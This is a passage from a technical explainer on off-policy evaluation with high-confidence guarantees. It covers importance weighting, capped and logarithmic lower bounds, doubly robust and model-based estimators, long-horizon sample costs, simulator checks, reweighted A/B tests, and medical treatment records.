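The formula comes from comparing variances. If every outcome has variance σ², a weighted average of the outcomes has variance σ² Σw² / (Σw)², and a plain average of m outcomes has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when m is n_eff. For the clinic, Σw is 100 × 5 + 400 × 1.25 = 1,000 and Σw² is 100 × 25 + 400 × 1.5625 = 3,125, so the effective sample size is 320.

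A low effective sample size is a reliable warning, but a high one is not a guarantee, because the formula only includes weights that appear in the sample. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which most patients have a 1/5 chance of getting the new treatment, but a small high-risk group has a chance of only 1/1000. Suppose this group makes up 1% of 10,000 patients, and the target policy would treat everyone. There is a 90% chance that none of the 100 high-risk patients got the treatment. In that case, the verifier sees only weights of 5 and 0 and computes an effective sample size of about 2,000, although she has no evidence about how the treatment affects the patients for whom it may be most dangerous.

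### What a long horizon costs

Importance weights multiply from step to step, so the effective sample size can shrink exponentially with the horizon. Suppose the logging policy chose between two drugs by flipping a coin on each of 20 days, and the target policy is deterministic, meaning it always picks the same drug in the same situation. A recorded trajectory has a positive weight only if the coin flips matched the target policy's choices on all 20 days, which has a 1 in 2²⁰ (1 in 1,048,576) chance of happening.

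A million trajectories therefore contain about one usable record on average. There is nearly a 40% chance that they contain none, in which case the estimated value is 0. If there is exactly one and the patient recovered fully, the estimate is 1,048,576/1,000,000, or about 1.05, which is above the maximum possible value. The estimator is still unbiased, meaning that its estimates would be correct on average over many such sets of records, but the estimate from a single set can be far off.

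A less rigid target policy has the same problem in a milder form. If it picks one drug with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, each day multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. After 20 days, the average squared weight is 1.64²⁰, or about 20,000, so the effective sample size of a million trajectories is about 50.

The number of usable records depends on how closely the two policies agree. If the logging policy had taken the target policy's action 95% of the time, about 36% of trajectories would match on all 20 days, leaving some 358,000 usable records out of a million. Off-policy evaluation over long horizons is therefore much more practical for a small change to existing practice than for a policy that departs from it every day.

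When rewards arrive along the way, the verifier can get a somewhat more precise estimate by weighting each reward only by the ratios up to the day it arrived, since later actions can't have affected it. This variant, called per-decision importance sampling, is also unbiased. It doesn't help if the only outcome is whether the patient is alive at the end.

### A lower bound from capped returns

A certificate needs a margin of error as well as an unbiased estimate. Hoeffding's inequality gives one for weighted returns, but the margin grows in proportion to the largest value they could take. In the coin-flip example that value is 2²⁰, so even with a million trajectories the margin at 95% confidence is about 1,283, for a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1. The empirical Bernstein bound is less sensitive to the range of the weighted returns, but its last term still includes that range.

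Thomas and colleagues cap the weighted returns so that the bound no longer depends on their range. The weighted returns of n independent trajectories, X₁ to Xₙ, are never negative, and each has expected value V, the target policy's value. The method replaces each Xᵢ with Yᵢ, the smaller of Xᵢ and a chosen cap c.

Capping can only lower the mean, because no Yᵢ exceeds its Xᵢ. Any lower bound on the mean of the capped returns is therefore also a lower bound on V. And since the capped returns lie between 0 and c, dividing them by c gives scores between 0 and 1, to which the empirical Bernstein bound applies. Multiplying the result by c gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

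V ≥ Ȳ − √( 2S ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1),

where Ȳ is the average of the capped returns and S is their sample variance. The largest possible weight has disappeared. This is Theorem 1 of the 2015 paper for a single cap. The full version allows a different cap for each trajectory, which is useful when the records come from several logging policies. Anderson's bound also avoids the range, but Thomas and colleagues point out that it requires all the trajectories to come from the same logging policy.

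A high cap makes the last term large, while a low cap discards too much of the mean. The verifier can't try every cap on her records and keep the one with the best bound, because she would be choosing among many candidates after seeing the results. Thomas and colleagues instead set aside 1/20 of the data, use its mean and variance to predict which cap will give the highest bound, and apply the theorem with that cap to the other 19/20. They call this scheme ad hoc, but the choice of split affects only how tight the bound is. The bound is valid as long as the records used to compute it were not used to choose the cap.

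Suppose that in the trial with the high-risk group, 70% of patients would recover if everyone got the new treatment. The verifier uses 500 of her 10,000 records to choose the cap. Without a cap, the largest possible weighted return is 1,000 and the last term would be about 0.9, so she could certify nothing. With a cap of 5, the last term is less than 0.005. The cap removes almost all of the high-risk group's contribution, but this group is only 1% of patients, so the mean falls by less than one percentage point. In a typical sample, the capped returns average 0.693, the square-root term is 0.048, and she can certify a recovery rate of 64%. With a direct trial on 9,500 patients, she could have certified nearly 69% using Hoeffding's inequality, but she would have had to give all of them an unproven treatment.

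### When the records lack an action altogether

Suppose the clinic never gave the new treatment to high-risk patients. Overlap then fails, and the weighted returns no longer average to the target policy's value. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues show that they average to that value minus the contribution of trajectories the logging policy could never have produced. If no return is negative, this missing contribution can't be negative either, so the average is at most the true value, which is all the proof of the capped bound requires.

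In effect, the bound assigns a return of zero to every decision the records don't cover. The certificate stays true, but it can understate the target policy's value. If half the policy's decisions had no counterpart in the records, the verifier could never certify a value above 50%, however many records she had.

This protection depends on zero being the worst possible outcome. If the clinic scored a recovery as 1, no change as 0 and a death as −1, a score of zero would overrate a treatment that killed every high-risk patient, and the lower bound could be false. Shifting the scale so that death scores 0 restores the protection. A similar problem arises with an upper limit on a failure rate. Weighting the recorded failures directly would count every unseen case as a success, so the verifier should compute a lower limit on the success rate and subtract it from 1.

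### Estimators that are more precise but assume more

For a single best guess, the importance-weighted average is seldom the most precise choice. Weighted importance sampling divides the weighted returns by the total weight instead of the number of records:

Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

If only one of a million coin-flip trajectories matches the target policy, this estimate is that trajectory's return, so it can't exceed 1. More generally, unusually large weights increase both the numerator and the denominator, so much of the variation cancels.

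Normalizing by the weights introduces bias. With a single record of positive weight, the weight cancels, and the estimate of the target policy's value is just the return that the logging policy got. As the number of records grows, the average weight approaches 1 if there is overlap, and the bias disappears. But the terms share a random denominator, so the inequalities for averages of independent scores no longer apply directly. The estimate also loses its protection against missing overlap, because cases without matching records drop out of the average instead of counting as zero.

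The bootstrap, which resamples the records, is a common substitute for an exact bound. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) combines it with a weighted estimator when an approximate bound is acceptable, and otherwise applies the capped bound to an unbiased estimator. In his guide to choosing a method, he asks whether it would be acceptable for the approximate method to return a bound on the logging policy's performance if the target policy is worse. This would be unacceptable to a verifier who wants to catch bad policies.

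**Fitted Q evaluation** avoids multiplying weights by predicting outcomes one decision at a time, starting from the end. Suppose again that treatment lasts 20 days. The analyst first fits a regression that predicts the final outcome from a patient's condition on day 20 and the drug given that day. For day 19, she fits another regression that predicts the value the day-20 regression assigns to the patient's next condition, with the drug the target policy would choose there. She continues back to day 1 and averages the predictions for the target policy's first actions. (The letter Q is the usual name for the expected remaining return after taking a given action in a given situation.)

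This uses much more of the records. A trajectory that departs from the target policy on day 3 has an importance weight of zero, but it still shows how patients responded to each drug on the other 19 days.

In exchange, the analyst has to trust her regressions. The usual sufficient condition is Bellman completeness. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, by Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, defines it as the requirement that, whenever a function from the chosen family is the prediction for one stage, the exact prediction it implies for the stage before is also in the family. If this fails, each regression adds an error that later ones can magnify. A richer family doesn't necessarily help, because the condition then has to hold for more functions.

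The bootstrap can put an interval around the estimate. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits work from 2021 with combining the bootstrap with off-policy evaluation and deriving theoretical guarantees, but still calls high-confidence off-policy evaluation "relatively underdeveloped". Resampling the same patients shows how much the estimate varies by chance, but not whether the regression has the wrong form, because the regression fitted to every resample would have the same defect.

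**Doubly robust estimation** combines a prediction with importance weights. For a single decision, the score of a record is

r̂(x,π) + w × ( r − r̂(x,a) ),

where r is the recorded outcome, r̂(x,a) is the predicted outcome of the recorded action, and r̂(x,π) is the average prediction for the target policy's action. The weight now multiplies only the prediction's error.

Suppose the target policy gives everyone the new drug, the lottery gave it to one patient in five, and a regression correctly predicts that 70% will recover on it. With importance weighting, a patient who got the drug and recovered scores 5, and everyone else scores 0. The doubly robust scores are 2.2 for a patient who got the drug and recovered, −2.8 for one who got it and did not recover, and 0.7 for everyone who got the old drug. Both sets of scores average 0.7, but the variance falls from about 3.0 to 1.05, so the clinic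 needs about a third as many records for the same precision.

If the logging probabilities are known, a bad prediction can't bias this estimate, because the second term cancels, on average, any error the prediction adds to the first. If the clinic also has to estimate the probabilities, "doubly robust" instead means that the estimate approaches the true value in large samples if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. A verifier with medical records then has no finite-sample guarantee unless she can also bound the errors in both. Over many decisions, the estimator applies a correction at each step, and the weights still multiply across steps.

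### Newer bounds for weighted records

Doubly robust scores can be negative, so the capping argument doesn't work for them. Waudby-Smith and colleagues limit the prediction where weights are large, so that no score falls below −k for a k chosen in advance. They then use the scores in the betting game, where this lower limit is enough to keep a small stake from putting the verifier in debt. She doesn't need to know the largest possible weight, and the weights can be unbounded.

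As with other betting bounds, she can check the result after every record and stop when she likes. The logging policy may also change as data come in, for example if the clinic adjusts its lottery to favour the drug that seems to be doing better, because each weight uses the probability that applied on the day. This allows what earlier work calls gated deployment, in which the old policy stays in use until the lower bound for the new one exceeds the old one's value. A logging policy that always picks the action it currently considers most promising doesn't qualify, because it never takes the others and so overlap fails.

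*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) introduced betting bounds for importance-weighted records but gave no theory of their width. Waudby-Smith and colleagues later gave an explicit formula for a version whose width shrinks at the best possible rate if the weighted outcomes have finite variance. In simulations with sample sizes fixed in advance, their intervals were narrower than those of the 2015 method, although they caution that the comparison was not comprehensive. A larger k makes the bound tighter when there are many records and looser when there are few.

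Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, replace the cap with a logarithm. In terms of rewards, a slightly simplified form of their bound is

V ≥ (1/n) Σ ln(1 + λXᵢ)/λ − ln(1/δ) / (λn),

for any positive λ chosen beforehand. With λ = 0.01, a weighted return of 5 becomes 4.9 and one of 1,000 becomes 240. The logarithm therefore acts as a soft cap, which hardly touches ordinary records and strongly compresses extreme ones.

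The bound comes from the product of the factors 1 + λXᵢ, whose average is (1 + λV)ⁿ when the records are independent. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds 1/δ times this average with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms, dividing by λn and using ln(1 + λV) ≤ λV gives the bound. Dividing each factor by its average, 1 + λV, turns the product into the wealth in a betting game with a constant stake, so this method is closely related to the previous one.

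The logarithmic bound doesn't require the verifier to set any records aside, and in the example with 10,000 patients it certifies about 65%, compared with 64% for the capped bound. The difference can be much larger. Sakhi and colleagues converted classification problems into simulated records of decisions and measured how far each bound fell short of the true value. In one problem with 256 records, the logarithmic bound fell short by 36%, an empirical Bernstein bound with capped weights by 92%, and a finite-sample bound for weighted importance sampling by 100%, so the last certified nothing. With 16,384 records, the shortfalls were 3.5%, 14% and 26%.

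They also compared ways of choosing among four policies, including the logging policy. Choosing the policy with the highest point estimate sometimes led to one worse than the logging policy. This did not happen in any of 110 trials when they chose the policy with the highest lower bound, because a policy whose good result depends on a few heavily weighted records gets a low bound.

Sakhi and colleagues state their results for single decisions and leave sequences to future work. The derivation above needs only independent, non-negative scores, so it also applies to the weighted returns of whole trajectories. But over long horizons the records may lack nearly all the information needed, and no way of smoothing the weights can supply it.

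### Lower limits on the cost of a long horizon

Suppose a treatment works only if the doctor makes the right choice on all 20 days, and the target policy makes a specific series of choices. The policy's value is 1 if all of those choices are right and 0 otherwise. If the logging policy made each day's choice by coin flip and no recorded trajectory matches the target policy throughout, the records look the same in both cases. No analysis of them can determine which value is correct, whether it uses weights, regressions or anything else. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one match, the verifier needs about 3.1 million trajectories for 20 days and more than 3 trillion for 40.

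Without an assumption that rules out cases like this one, therefore, every method needs exponentially many samples, not just importance weighting. Tkachuk and colleagues prove that concentrability and linear realizability are together sufficient to avoid this if the verifier also has whole trajectories and knows the logging policy.

**Concentrability** means that, at every stage, no policy is more than C₀ times as likely as the logging policy to reach a given situation and take a given action there, where C₀ is a constant.

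In the treatment that requires 20 right choices, the target policy always makes all 20 correctly, while the coin-flipping policy does so with probability 2⁻²⁰. C₀ is therefore at least 2²⁰, and it still grows exponentially with the length of treatment. But suppose a patient's condition is always good, fair or poor, and each of these occurs at least 10% of the time on every day under the coin-flipping policy. Every combination of condition and drug then occurs at least 5% of the time, and C₀ is at most 20 however long the treatment lasts. A million records may contain no trajectory that matches the target policy on all 20 days and still contain at least tens of thousands of examples of every decision it would make.

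With only three conditions, the analyst could estimate each day's effects separately and chain them together. But real patients differ in so many ways that hardly any two are in the same situation, so she needs a way to generalize from one to another.

**Linear realizability** supplies this. The analyst describes each combination of situation and action by d known numbers, called features, such as temperature, age and dose. For every policy and every stage, the expected remaining return must be exactly a weighted sum of these same features, with weights that may depend on the policy and stage.

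Under these conditions, Tkachuk and colleagues show that the number of trajectories needed to estimate the target policy's value within ε is on the order of

C₀⁵ H⁷ d³ / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the horizon from 20 to 40 multiplies this by 128, whereas in the coin-flip example it multiplies the number of trajectories by about a million.

Neither condition is easy to weaken. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that good coverage and realizability are not enough if the records consist of separate decisions from an arbitrary distribution instead of whole trajectories. Even with a concentrability constant of at most 16, two features and three decisions, the number of samples must grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of possible situations, which may be extremely large. Tkachuk and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Jia and others for the case where the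 function family contains the expected returns of only the target policy, rather than of every policy. The number of samples needed is then exponential in the horizon again, even with whole trajectories and good coverage.

Whole trajectories help when the choice of action hardly matters. Suppose two drugs have the same total benefit, but one gives all of it today and the other gives half today and half tomorrow. The features may describe both choices with identical numbers and still satisfy linear realizability. But fitted Q evaluation has to predict today's benefit and tomorrow's value separately, and identical features can't distinguish the two drugs. Bellman completeness can therefore fail even though realizability holds.

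Tkachuk and colleagues' solution is to skip situations where the choice of action hardly matters. In those situations, the method keeps whatever action the logging policy took, adds up the recorded rewards, and resumes its predictions at the next situation where the choice does matter. Identifying that next situation requires a record of the whole trajectory. The analyst doesn't know in advance which situations to skip, so the method considers many possibilities. It builds on a closely related method for finding a good policy, which the authors know of no computationally efficient way to run.

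The formula describes how the required number of trajectories grows, but a verifier can't use it to plan a study. With C₀ = 2, d = 5, 20 decisions and an error of 1 on a total return between 0 and 20, it gives about 5 trillion trajectories, before including any constant factors. At this horizon, plain importance weighting of coin-flip records would need only a few billion for the same accuracy. The polynomial method would need fewer trajectories only at considerably longer horizons.

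The conditions are also hard to check. Linear realizability must hold for every possible policy, including those nobody has tried, and concentrability must hold for every situation such policies could reach. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that applying linear bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network can produce misleading confidence. He recommends testing whether the regression's errors on fresh data grow with the horizon, and not deploying a policy when coverage is poor. Such tests can expose a bad model, but passing them doesn't prove that the assumptions hold. If the clinic drew lots and recorded the probabilities, the capped bound needs neither assumption, and a lack of matching records weakens its certificate without making it false.

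## Checking the bounds where the true value is known

In a simulator, a researcher can run the target policy a million times and learn its value almost exactly. She can then generate records under a logging policy, compute a bound from them, and check it against that value. The bound may be false, or it may be true but too low to be useful. One set of records is enough to show that a bound is too low, but measuring how often a procedure gives false bounds takes many sets, because a procedure can fail far more often than it should and still give a true bound most of the time.

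### Four bounds from the same records

Mountain car is a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Thomas and colleagues recorded 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 decisions under a mediocre policy and used them to bound the value of an adjusted version of it. They scaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1, and the importance-weighted returns averaged 0.191. From these records they computed four lower bounds at 95% confidence:

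| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Capped returns (the 2015 theorem) | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The last two bounds are worthless because they fall below 0, and the quantity they bound is already known to lie between 0 and 1. Both depend on the largest weighted return that could occur. In some situation, the target policy was nearly three times as likely as the logging policy to take a certain action. If the car met that situation at all 20 steps, took that action each time and still earned a perfect return of 1, its weighted return would be about 1.5 billion. (The paper gives 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion, but both failed bounds imply the smaller number.) With 100,000 trajectories, Hoeffding's margin is nearly 6 million, about 0.4% of this largest return. The empirical Bernstein bound multiplies the largest return by less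 than one ten-thousandth, which still leaves about 130,000.

The largest weighted return in the sample was about 316. Anderson's bound uses only the sampled returns, so the hypothetical 1.5 billion doesn't affect it. With 100,000 trajectories, the bound is equivalent to setting the highest 0.43% of the weighted returns, about 430 of them, to zero. This lowered the average from 0.191 to 0.055, so those trajectories must have supplied more than 70% of the estimate.

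Capping keeps most of what those trajectories contribute. The best cap was around 100, where the term that depends on the cap accounts for only about 0.009 of the gap between 0.191 and 0.154. The rest comes from the variance of the capped returns and from the part of the mean that the cap removes.

Thomas and colleagues give the weighted average for this test but not the policy's true value, and they used a single set of records. The comparison therefore shows how tight the four bounds are, but not how often any of them is false.

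### Two million visitors or thirty-six thousand

For a more realistic test, Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that Adobe had fitted to data from a large company's website. A trajectory is 20 decisions about which of two classes of advertisement to show a visitor, and its return is the number of clicks. Over a million simulated trajectories each, the existing policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one about 0.086, or 12% more.

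The capped lower bound on the new policy's value was 0.077 clicks with two million trajectories recorded under the existing policy, and 0.0803 with five million. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. Thomas and colleagues then added a million trajectories from the new policy itself. The bound printed for this case is 0.81, which is nearly ten times the policy's true value and presumably a misprint for 0.081.

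With two million trajectories, the bound exceeds the existing policy's value by only 0.0005. The paper calls this a guaranteed improvement, but the existing policy's value is itself an estimate from a million simulated trajectories, with a standard error of about 0.0003. The margin with five million trajectories is much larger.

The company could instead have run a live trial, showing each policy's recommendations to randomly chosen visitors. If clicks at different steps are independent, the usual normal approximation implies that the trial would need about 11,000 trajectories per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level, or about 14,000 with a two-sided test.

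The two guarantees differ, so this comparison does not establish that records are over a hundred times less efficient. The 80% is the chance that the trial succeeds if the difference is as large as it really was, which the company would not know beforehand. The trial's 5% chance of a false alarm also relies on the normal approximation, whereas the capped bound's 5% is a proved maximum for any number of trajectories. A fairer comparison applies the empirical Bernstein bound to trajectories from the new policy. No trajectory can have more than 20 clicks, so about 36,000 trajectories would typically be enough to certify 0.077.

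Using the records therefore requires about 55 times as many trajectories for the same guarantee. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect two million records in about a week without showing anyone an advertisement chosen by an untested policy. A hospital with 2,000 patients a year could not collect that many records in a reasonable time.

### Finding a policy and then certifying it

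So far, someone else has supplied the target policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an algorithm that uses a fifth of the recorded trajectories to choose a single candidate policy and the other four-fifths to test it once. If the lower bound on the candidate's value reaches a baseline set by the user, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Because the search doesn't use the test records, the chance of returning a policy whose value is below the baseline is at most δ.

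The algorithm can use the capped bound or one of two approximate substitutes, a t-test that assumes the average weighted return is normally distributed or a bootstrap corrected for skewed data. To measure how often each method errs, Thomas and colleagues drew samples of 20 to 2,000 numbers from a skewed distribution with a known mean, with 100,000 trials. The capped bound was never false, although a 5% chance of error would have allowed thousands of false bounds. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5% at every sample size. The t-test's error rate began below 5% and rose towards it as the samples grew.

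The t-test's lower bound errs on the safe side. When a sample happens to include a few very large numbers, its average is too high, but its standard deviation is also high, which pulls the lower bound back down. An upper bound doesn't get this correction, because a sample that misses the rare large numbers has both a low average and a low standard deviation.

The distribution in this test also had a much lighter upper tail than importance-weighted returns can have. The largest of 100,000 draws from it would typically be about seven times the mean, whereas the largest weighted return in the mountain-car records was more than 1,600 times the mean. The bootstrap's good error rate in this test is therefore weak evidence about its error rate over long horizons.

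On mountain car, the algorithm found and certified a better policy from 900 trajectories with the capped bound, and a repeated version that used the bootstrap needed as few as 50. Both numbers are far below the 100,000 in the earlier experiment, partly because the algorithm uses the first fifth of the records to predict which policies would pass the test, then picks the one that seems best among those.

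With few records, these predictions are often too optimistic, and the candidate then fails its test. Thomas and colleagues therefore consider only mixtures of the logging policy and a new one. If the logging policy takes an action 40% of the time, a candidate that mixes the two equally must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. They choose the proportions by cross-validation on the first fifth of the records. This reduced the 900 trajectories to 400.

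Thomas and colleagues then ran the algorithm repeatedly, letting it collect new records with each policy it approved, and counted how often it approved one that was worse than the baseline. This never happened in a small grid world or in an advertising simulator, and on mountain car it happened less than 0.6% of the time with any of the three bounds. These low rates are better evidence for the whole procedure than for the bounds, because the algorithm can approve a bad policy only if its search proposes one. If the search mostly finds good policies, the bounds are rarely tested.

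The repeated version also violates an assumption behind the guarantee. It reuses old test records to test later candidates, although those records have already influenced which policy ran next and therefore which candidates came up. The strict guarantee therefore holds only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues argue that the records' influence on later candidates is small and far outweighed by the conservatism of the capped bound. The measured error rates are consistent with this argument, but only for these three problems.

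### Bootstrap intervals and wrong models

Hanna and colleagues (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, give up the strict guarantee to further reduce the number of trajectories needed. In their first method, the analyst resamples the recorded trajectories, fits a model of how situations follow one another, and simulates the target policy in that model to estimate its average return. She repeats this many times and uses the value that 95% of the averages exceed as the lower bound. The second method bootstraps a weighted doubly robust estimate.

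Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on mountain car and on a simulated task in which an agent must navigate between cliffs. They computed the true values from a million runs of the target policy. Both methods generally came close to the true value with fewer trajectories than bootstrapped importance weighting needed. Their error rates were near or below the permitted 5%, except when they had only about two trajectories to resample.

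In the cliff task, the agent's movements follow linear equations with random noise. When Hanna and colleagues fitted a linear model, the first method worked well. When they fitted a nonlinear model that could not represent the true equations, the bound settled well below the true value, and more data did not help. The bound was still true, but only because this model happened to be too pessimistic. They warn that a wrong model can just as easily be too optimistic, in which case more data would make the analyst more confident in a false bound.

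They derived a limit on the model's bias that could in principle be subtracted from the bound. But this limit depends on the largest possible return and is so loose that subtracting it would cancel the savings in data. They suggest using it only as a guide to where model-based estimates are likely to be poor, and checking the model's predictions on records that weren't used to fit it.

In preliminary experiments, bootstrapped importance weighting gave overconfident bounds when returns could be negative. Most trajectories have weights close to zero, so a typical sample pulls the estimate towards zero. As with the capped bound, this pull is safe only if zero is the worst possible return, so Hanna and colleagues rescaled all returns to lie between 0 and 1.

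For policies whose safety somebody must strictly guarantee, they recommend the exact bounds, provided there are enough records.

### Adding synthetic records

When records are scarce, an analyst can also train a generative model on them to produce more. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects confidence intervals. Simply pooling real and synthetic trajectories made the intervals very narrow, but they missed the true value in all four test problems. In an inventory problem, for example, the pooled interval was about 55 wide. The policy's true value was −428.5, while the estimate from the model alone was about −100.

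Their own method corrects for this. It averages the returns of synthetic trajectories generated under the target policy, then adds a correction from real trajectories held out from the model's training. For each real trajectory, the correction is its importance-weighted return minus the average return of synthetic trajectories that begin in the same situation. If the model overestimates returns by 300, the correction is about −300 on average. The interval around the result relies on the normal approximation.

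The next table compares intervals from importance weighting of the real records alone with those from the corrected method. The last column shows how often the corrected method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in repeated runs.

| Test problem | True value | Width, real records only | Width, corrected method | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | −428.5 | 1,930 | 1,918 | 96% of 50 runs |
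| Simulated sepsis patients | −0.56 | 1.58 | 1.19 | 96% of 50 runs |
| Simulated running robot | 1,976 | 282 | 282 | 96% of 25 runs |
| Hospital records (potassium doses) | 0.746 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 98% of 50 runs |

The correction restored coverage but removed nearly all the precision that the synthetic records had seemed to add. Only the sepsis intervals became clearly narrower. The inventory interval is more than four times as wide as the value it describes, so it helps little in deciding whether to use the policy. Mandyam and colleagues expect the method to help most when outcomes are highly random and the generative model is good.

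The coverage figures are also imprecise because they come from only 50 runs. If a method's intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time, they would still contain it in at least 46 of 50 runs (92%) about one time in nine. Fifty runs can expose a badly broken method, but they can't distinguish 95% coverage from 90%. The proof behind the corrected method doesn't establish its coverage for small samples, because the guarantee holds only as the numbers of real and synthetic trajectories grow without limit.

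A second method in *PERRY* produces intervals for cases that all begin in one given situation. Its coverage ranged from 92% to 98%. Mandyam and colleagues compared it with bootstrapping a fitted Q function, which gave an interval that was too narrow and missed the true value in three of the four problems.

Mandyam and colleagues also measured what happens when the analyst is wrong about the logging policy. In the inventory problem, where the logging policy chose among 11 actions with equal probability (about 0.091 each), they gave the estimator probabilities that were too high for five actions and too low for five others. An error of 0.005 made little difference. With an error of 0.01, or about 11% of the true probability, coverage fell to 90% for the corrected method and 84% for the second method. With an error of 0.02, coverage was 82% and 84%. An analyst who has to estimate the probabilities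 from doctors' decisions could easily be off by this much, and the interval would not be any wider to reflect the error.

Two larger benchmark studies from 2021, one by Voloshin, Le and others and one by Fu and others, compare single best estimates by their distance from the true value. The second also compares how well the estimates rank a set of policies. These benchmarks can help an analyst choose an estimator, but they don't test certificates, because an estimator can score well and still have intervals that miss the true value too often.

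### Live trials of recommender systems

Companies that recommend videos or products run direct trials constantly. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns visitors to system A or system B and compares the two groups' average outcomes. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) write in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* that companies usually screen out poor candidates with off-policy estimates, but decide by A/B test because off-policy estimates are much less accurate than A/B tests.

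But Konishi and colleagues found the opposite for choosing between two similar systems. In one of their simulations, the ordinary A/B comparison picked the worse system 27% of the time. An importance-weighted comparison that used only records from system A picked the worse system 9% of the time, although its estimates of each system's value varied more.

The off-policy comparison has this advantage because it uses the same visitors for both systems. If the recorded visitors happen to be unusually keen on videos, both estimates are too high, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the error. In an A/B test, each system gets different visitors, so one group may be keener than the other, and subtraction doesn't remove that error. The advantage disappears when the systems are very different, because a few records then get enormous weights.

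Several papers from 2026 combine the two approaches. They keep the A/B test as it is and change only the calculation afterwards. Konishi and colleagues multiply each outcome by

(π_A − π_B) / (π_A + π_B),

where π_A and π_B are the probabilities with which the two systems would have made the recommendation that the visitor actually got. They average the results within each group and add the two averages. A recommendation that only A would make counts fully in A's favour, and one that only B would make counts fully against it. One that both would make with the same probability doesn't count at all. No weight lies outside −1 and 1, so none can explode. If the systems never make the same recommendation, the result is the ordinary A/B comparison.

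Suppose visitors finish the first of two clips 50% of the time and the second 40%. System A shows the first clip with probability 0.6 and system B with probability 0.4, so A's completion rate is 46% and B's is 44%. Every outcome now has a weight of 0.2 or −0.2. The estimated difference is still two percentage points on average, but its variance is about a fourteenth of the ordinary estimate's, so the company needs about a fourteenth as many visitors for the same precision.

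Konishi and colleagues tested the method on KuaiRec, a dataset from a Chinese video app that covers 1,411 users and 3,327 videos and records how much of each video each user watched. Almost no user-video pair is missing, so they could compute the true value of any recommender. They built artificial recommenders, simulated A/B tests between them 10,000 times, and counted wrong choices. When the recommenders were moderately different, the ordinary comparison needed 350 to 400 samples to reduce wrong choices to 5%, while their method needed 100 to 200.

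This 5% is the error rate for one pair of recommenders with a particular difference in value, not the δ of a certificate. If two systems were almost equally good, either method would pick the worse one nearly half the time. A verifier would still have to put a valid interval around the new estimate to turn it into a certificate, although the smaller variance would make that interval narrower.

The reweighted comparison can also have a higher variance than the ordinary one. If every visitor watches exactly ten minutes whatever the system recommends, the ordinary difference is always zero, while the reweighted estimate varies with the recommendations visitors happen to get. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, removes this problem by subtracting a constant from every outcome before weighting it. He proves that, with the best constant, the variance is never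 larger than in the ordinary comparison, and is smaller if the systems ever make the same recommendation and its outcome varies at all.

Jeunen also shows that an equal split of visitors is not always best. In one simulation, the existing system made the same safe choice at least 95% of the time, and the new one spread half its choices over 100 options. Giving the new system about 81% of the visitors reduced the variance by 18% compared with an equal split. A company that is worried about the new system may reasonably accept the larger variance of an equal split.

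Most recommenders serve the same visitor many times, so earlier recommendations can affect later outcomes. Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026), in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, extend the idea to whole trajectories, using a family of estimators that includes the ordinary A/B comparison as a special case. They point out that if a company tests a system against an identical copy of itself, the ordinary comparison is still just as noisy, even though the recommendation probabilities alone show that the difference is zero. As in off-policy evaluation, longer trajectories leave less overlap to exploit.

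All of these methods require the probability that each system would have made each recommendation. Many systems choose partly at random and can record this probability. For a language model, the probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (the words or parts of words it generates one at a time). Jeunen warns that these products can take a lot of computation and be numerically unstable.

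None of the gains that Konishi and colleagues or Jeunen report come from live traffic. KuaiRec contains real viewing data, but the recommenders and A/B tests were artificial, and Jeunen's data are entirely synthetic. He advises readers to trust his simulations' ordering of the methods but not the exact size of the savings. He also mentions work by Zhang and others on ranking in an online marketplace, which uses disagreement between two rankings to reduce noise in online experiments.

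Simulations also can't show how often an off-policy estimate correctly predicts the result of a live trial. A simulator generates the old records and the new trial by the same rules, so the two agree except for chance. On a real site, the visitors and the videos may have changed between the records and the trial. Measuring the agreement takes a long series of live trials, with an off-policy estimate recorded before each one. In a 2018 paper, Gilotte and others compared off-policy estimates with live A/B tests on a large commercial recommender and found the standard capped and normalized estimators unsatisfactory for personalized product recommendations. Sakhi and colleagues still consider off-policy evaluation too unreliable in realistic conditions to replace A/B tests in general.

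## Medical records and the sepsis treatment policies

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a common test case for off-policy evaluation in medicine. Patients in intensive care get intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give and when, so hospital records contain many different treatments of similar patients. But researchers can't check an estimate by running a new policy on those patients, as they could in a simulator.

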